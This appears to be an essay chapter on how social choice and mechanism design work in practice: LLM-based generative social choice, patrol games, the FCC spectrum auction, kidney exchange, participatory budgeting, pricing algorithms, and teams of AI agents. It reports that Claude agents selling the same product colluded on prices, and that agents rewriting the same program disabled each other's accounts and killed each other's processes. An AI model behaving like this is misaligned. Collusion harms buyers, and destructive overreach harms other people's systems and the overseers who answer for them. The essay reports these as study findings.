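Sometimes no single statement can represent everyone. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a method that produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. It asks a language model two kinds of question, or queries:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
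- A generative query takes a set of people and a number $r$, and asks for the statement whose $r$-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

Suppose 100 people need five statements. The process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining people. If 60 people share one view and 40 share another, the larger group gets three statements and the smaller group two, whereas a series of majority votes could give the larger group all five.

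The process guarantees "balanced justified representation", which means that no 20 people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher while each rates their assigned statement below 5. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the process removed one of its members. All 20 were still present, so the generative query could have returned their preferred statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it returned must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone assigned to that statement, including the removed member, therefore rated it at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

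The proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step.

A large group's opinions may not fit in a model's context window. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough if people's preferences are not too complex, and that the sample size needed does not depend on how many people take part. But for five statements, opinions that vary along three dimensions and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, their formula gives a sample of about 12,000 people times an unspecified constant. The result is therefore more relevant to a national consultation than to a meeting.

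In the pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the process produced five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well their assigned statement captured their views. Eighty-four chose one of the top two levels, "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a level below "well". Using new people is a good test of whether the statements describe the wider population, but it does not show whether people would accept a decision based on the statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) developed the approach into a system called PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*.

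### Predicted votes and real consent

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both use predictions in place of some votes, and those predictions can be wrong. In the Habermas Machine, a wrong prediction can eliminate a draft before anyone sees it, but people vote on the statements that remain. In generative social choice, predictions help decide both what the statements contain and whom each one represents. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or belong to underrepresented groups. It suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

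The essay also points out that the Habermas Machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. Someone who exaggerates might pull the group statement towards their side, much as a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. The effect of exaggerating is hard to predict because two language models turn the opinions into the final statement.

Critics also question whether agreeing on a text is enough. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may miss benefits of meeting in person, such as building relationships, and that their system does not check facts. They say it should be part of a larger process with a balanced selection of participants. This reasonably answers the fear that a machine will make binding decisions, but it also limits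 their claim to drafting proposals.

A system that maximises endorsement among a thousand people may produce bland statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes dividing the people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time in two more rounds. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the experiments tested only small groups.

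A simpler voting rule might also make the process easier to trust. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), the computer scientist says some voting rules with attractive properties are hard to explain even to experts. Her group has explored whether careful discussion before a vote would let people use a very simple rule and still get a good outcome.

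## Evidence from systems in use

Airports, regulators, hospitals and cities have used ideas from game theory, mechanism design and social choice to make decisions that bind people. Few of them ran the old method alongside the new one, so it is often hard to tell how much of a result came from the new method.

### Patrols against attackers who can watch

Police at Los Angeles airport cannot put a checkpoint on every road or a dog team in every terminal, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing a target. In 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. It models patrolling as a commitment game in which the police move first by choosing the probability that each place gets a patrol. ARMOR gives more valuable targets higher probabilities and then draws each day's schedule at random, so an attacker who has worked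 out the probabilities still can't know where the next day's patrols will be.

ARMOR allows for several types of attacker but assumes that each picks its best target without error. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard introduced in Boston harbour in 2011, assumes that attackers make mistakes and choose target $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_i}$. Here $U_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff given the patrols, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably attackers pick the better target. If one pier is worth 2 to an attacker and another 1, an attacker who never errs always chooses the first. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker chooses the second 27% of the time, so the second pier also needs some protection.

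Attacks on airports and ports are too rare for a count of them to show whether either program works. The Coast Guard instead had a team play the role of attackers and assess the port before and after the change. The team judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, and patrol logs showed that the old schedules had followed a weekly pattern. This is good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but much weaker evidence of how a real attacker would respond, because for that it relies on one team's judgement about one port.

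Fare inspections on Los Angeles trains allowed a better test, because fare evaders are common. In 2014, Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues compared schedules from a commitment game with random schedules that officers could adjust using their own judgement. Their model included an MDP, because officers who stop to write a ticket miss the next train and need a new instruction. Officers following the game's schedules caught more fare evaders in the same time. This shows that the program sent officers to better places, but the trial was too short to give passengers much chance to learn the new schedules, so it doesn't show that evaders respond as the game predicts.

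Wildlife rangers know more about their opponents, because poachers leave snares behind. Tambe's group also developed PAWS, which uses patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares. In 2017, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues reported a five-month test across more than 450 square kilometres of a protected area in Uganda. Rangers found roughly ten times as many signs of snaring per kilometre walked where the predicted risk was high as where it was low.

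PAWS fits a model of poachers' behaviour to data instead of assuming that they solve a game, so the test supports its forecasts more than any equilibrium calculation. The test also doesn't show that patrols reduce poaching. In 2021, Lily Xu and colleagues found in park records that poaching was less likely where rangers had recently patrolled more. Deterrence may explain some of this, but rangers also remove the snares they find, and poachers may have moved to unpatrolled areas.

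### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paid television stations to give up their channels and sold the frequencies to mobile phone companies. Stations that refused to sell could stay on air, but the FCC could move them to another channel. It therefore had to buy out enough stations for the rest to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other.

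The buying part was a descending-price auction. Suppose three neighbouring stations would interfere with each other if they shared a channel, and only two channels remain. Staying on air is worth 50 to station A, 30 to B and 20 to C. The auction offers each station 100 to go off air, then gradually lowers the price. A drops out at 50 and keeps broadcasting, and B does the same at 30. Both channels are now taken, so C no longer fits. Its price freezes at 30, and the FCC pays it that amount to go off air.

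A station with a single owner cannot do better than staying in the auction until the price falls to what broadcasting is worth to the owner. Owners can see this more easily than they can see why truthful bidding is best under VCG. VCG would also have required the FCC to find the exact best set of stations to buy. The actual auction scaled each station's price by the number of people it served and the interference it caused.

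Before lowering a station's price, the auction had to check whether that station could still fit alongside those that had already dropped out. This problem is NP-complete, and the national version had thousands of stations and millions of constraints. In simulations that Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown published in 2018, the FCC's checking program solved more than 95% of the cases within the time allowed. If the program ran out of time, the auction treated the station as one that didn't fit, which could make the FCC pay too much but could not leave it with stations that interfered.

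The FCC started with a high target and lowered it each time the phone companies' bids did not cover what the stations would have received.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Total price for the stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion |

The phone companies bid roughly $20 billion or a little more in every stage, so only the fourth stage could close. They paid $19.8 billion. Of that, $10.05 billion went to 175 stations, and more than $7 billion went to the Treasury after other costs.

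Those sums show that the auction worked at national scale, but not that another design would have done worse. In simulations by Newman and colleagues, the auction came close to the best possible result in a restricted setting and clearly beat the alternatives nationally. But these results depend on assumptions about what each station was worth to its owner, which only the owners knew.

The guarantee of honest bidding also fails for owners of several stations. In the example, suppose one company owns B and C. If it withdraws B at the start, A still drops out at 50, and C's price freezes at 50 instead of 30. The company gains 20, although the same stations stay on air. Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues pointed out that investment firms had bought stations before the auction and that withdrawing some of them in this way could have raised what the government paid.

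### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney their body would reject. In a kidney exchange, two such patient-donor pairs can swap donors, or three can trade in a cycle. Most countries ban payment for organs, so the exchange has to work without prices. In 2004, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a version of the top trading cycles method for kidney exchange. Most exchanges in use have a computer look for the set of cycles that produces the most transplants, often with extra weight for patients who are hard to match.

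Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out after their own relative had received a kidney, and the next pair would have given a kidney without receiving one. Operating simultaneously limits cycles to two or three pairs, and finding the best set of cycles is NP-hard when cycles of three are allowed.

A chain avoids this limit by starting with a donor who wants nothing in return. That donor gives to the first patient, the first patient's relative gives to the second, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so the operations can be months apart. In 2009, Michael Rees and colleagues described a chain that produced ten transplants over eight months.

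Chains also lose fewer transplants on average than cycles when a planned transplant falls through, for instance because a late blood test shows the kidney is unsuitable. Suppose each planned transplant has a 70% chance of going ahead. A cycle of three goes ahead only if all three transplants can, so it produces $3 \times 0.7^3 \approx 1.0$ transplants on average. A chain of three keeps every transplant before the first failure, so it produces $0.7 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^3 \approx 1.5$.

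These calculations assume that the exchange knows about all the pairs, but hospitals decide which ones to enter. Suppose hospital H has two pairs that could swap with each other. Each could instead swap with a different pair from another hospital, which would produce four transplants. H's patients get two transplants either way, so H gains nothing by entering its pairs and avoids paperwork and delay by keeping them. If the other hospital had only one suitable pair, the exchange might match it with one of H's pairs and leave H's other patient without a kidney, so H would lose a transplant by taking part. Itai Ashlagi and Roth discuss this problem in a 2014 paper. No rule can always arrange the most transplants and also give every hospital a reason to enter all its pairs.

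Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem in the United States in 2019. Individual hospitals, not the national exchanges, arranged most exchange transplants. The researchers estimated how many transplants pools of different sizes produce and found that most hospitals were too small to match their patients efficiently. They concluded that fixing the market could increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. One of their remedies is a points system, in which a hospital earns credit for entering pairs that help others and spends it when its own patients need a match.

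The range is wide, and the estimate comes from a model rather than a trial. Even so, the bottleneck appears to have been the hospitals rather than the matching program. Early versions of the theory had mainly considered the incentives of patients and their surgeons.

### Sharing out a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects their city should pay for. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose 100 residents, 60 in the north and 40 in the south, vote on how to spend 100,000 euros:

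| Project | Cost in euros | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Northern park | 50,000 | 60 northerners |
| Northern library | 50,000 | 55 northerners |
| Southern playground | 30,000 | 40 southerners |
| Northern cycle racks | 20,000 | 30 northerners |

The usual rule funds the park and the library, and the south gets nothing.

The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron developed, instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 1,000 euros. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it. In the version that cities use, the method starts with the project that has the most supporters, and voters whose money has nearly run out count for less. The park's supporters pay 833 euros each and have 167 left, which is too little for the library or the racks. The southerners pay 750 euros each for the playground.

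That leaves 20,000 euros unspent. One remedy is to rerun the calculation with larger imaginary shares until the winning projects use up the real budget. With 1,500 euros each, the park's supporters have 667 left after paying for it. The 30 who want cycle racks can now pay for them, while the library is still too expensive. The city funds the park, the playground and the racks for exactly 100,000 euros. More generally, if a tenth of the voters all want the same projects, they can decide how to spend about a tenth of the money.

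The Polish town of Wieliczka adopted the method in 2023 for a fund of one million złoty, and the Swiss city of Aarau used it later that year to distribute 50,000 francs. In Aarau, 17 of 33 projects won. The usual rule, applied to the same votes, would have funded seven, because it spends more on large, popular projects.

Running both rules on the same ballots isolates the effect of counting them differently, but residents might have proposed other projects or voted differently under the usual rule. The number of winning projects is also a poor measure of welfare, since one swimming pool may be worth more to a city than ten benches. Joshua Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that people in experiments with an imaginary city budget considered equal shares fairer than the usual rule. This supports using the method to share out influence, but nobody has shown that it leaves residents better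 off.

### Petrol stations that price by algorithm

German petrol stations provide the best evidence so far on whether pricing software keeps prices high outside simulations. The stations must report every price change to the government, and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to compare profit margins before and after stations adopted the software.

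No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many of the shifts came around the time the software spread.

A station might adopt software because its market is already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters. When a brand adopts the software nationwide, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to use it for reasons that have little to do with that town.

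| Market | Change in margins, early estimates |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

On a margin of 10 cents a litre, the last figure would be nearly 3 cents. The published version has the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

This pattern counts against innocent explanations such as better demand prediction or saved labour, which should also have benefited stations without competitors. Margins also took about a year to rise after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

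The comparison could be unreliable because the researchers may have misclassified some stations, and a brand that buys new software may change other things at the same time. The study also can't show why margins rose. Harrington (2024) notes that many of the stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. An outside developer can design its product with the whole market in mind, so the high prices may reflect that design rather than anything the programs learned separately. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses the possibility that a software company acts as a hub through which its customers collude.

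### What the law forbids

The cause matters legally because competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly forbids agreements between rivals. If two programs separately learn not to undercut each other, there may be no agreement. In 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

Most enforcement therefore concerns shared data. RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued it for using competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may train its software on such data only when they are at least a year old. A year later, a federal court approved a separate settlement that gives renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M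 to renters*). The settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a dispute over whether the federal settlement also ends claims that a group of states brought against the company. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in the District of Columbia cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date.

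Some states have passed new laws. New York's law bans software that coordinates rents among landlords, but a federal court has blocked part of it on constitutional grounds, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026). In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue that such laws are so fragmented and vague that companies can't tell what is legal.

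That complaint would apply even more strongly to a law against programs that learn high prices on their own, because the law would have to define what price is too high. But a ban on sharing private data would not cover such programs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight Claude agents sold the same product, with the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

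### Teams of agents at AI laboratories

The largest teams of language-model agents with published results have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in the proof language Lean. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab (2026), duplicated each other's work.

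The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements to prove and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to choose their next task, and a researcher occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this caught several false statements early.

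*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that replaced the platform and the researcher with a simple hierarchy and general-purpose tools.

| | September proof | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | A third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |
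| Who assigned work | Agents chose from the graph; a researcher set some priorities | One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers |

The helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. It can process many agents' entries at once without mixing them up. Each agent wrote in its own copy of the project and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them.

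The later run was faster, but that doesn't show that a lead agent is better than a graph, because the run also used a newer model and many more agents. Its agents also started with a list of 60 statements that marked out the route, along with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved.

Neither run used an auction, payments or a voting rule to divide the work. The agents shared a goal, so they had no reason to misreport what they could do. They faced the problem that a Dec-POMDP describes, and the graph and the database eased it by giving them common information. They also did not need to vote on whether a proof was right. When Lean can check an answer, one agent with a correct proof is enough, however many others have failed.

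An earlier project at Anthropic worked without a lead agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. The agents allocated tasks first come, first served, which is about the simplest allocation rule possible. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to the shared code, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

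OpenAI's staff did more of the directing in the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others tried to prove the opposite. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

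A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost millions of dollars. OpenAI has not disclosed who assigned tasks within a group or how agents settled disagreements. It also has not published a comparison with the same number of agents working alone, so the proof does not show how much the messages helped.

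Anthropic compared a team of 45 agents with independent agents in a search for software security flaws. The team shared a forum, and a separate agent decided which of their finds were new and real. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the team's finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods seemed about equally efficient.

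Naming a leader does not always help. Anthropic also had teams of agents build a fantasy game, and in some teams a "CEO" agent assigned tasks to the others. The games were bad with or without a CEO. Newer models had fewer clashes over code than older ones, but most of them did so by rarely working on the same files.

A shared database is not enough when agents have different goals. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed sabotage and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's processes. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents had no agreed procedure for settling the conflict, so the outcome depended on the model.

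Conflicts like this may become common as people send their own agents to work with other people's. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared things such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. Both remedies are rules imposed from outside the group, and neither gives an agent a reason to report honestly how much its user wants something.
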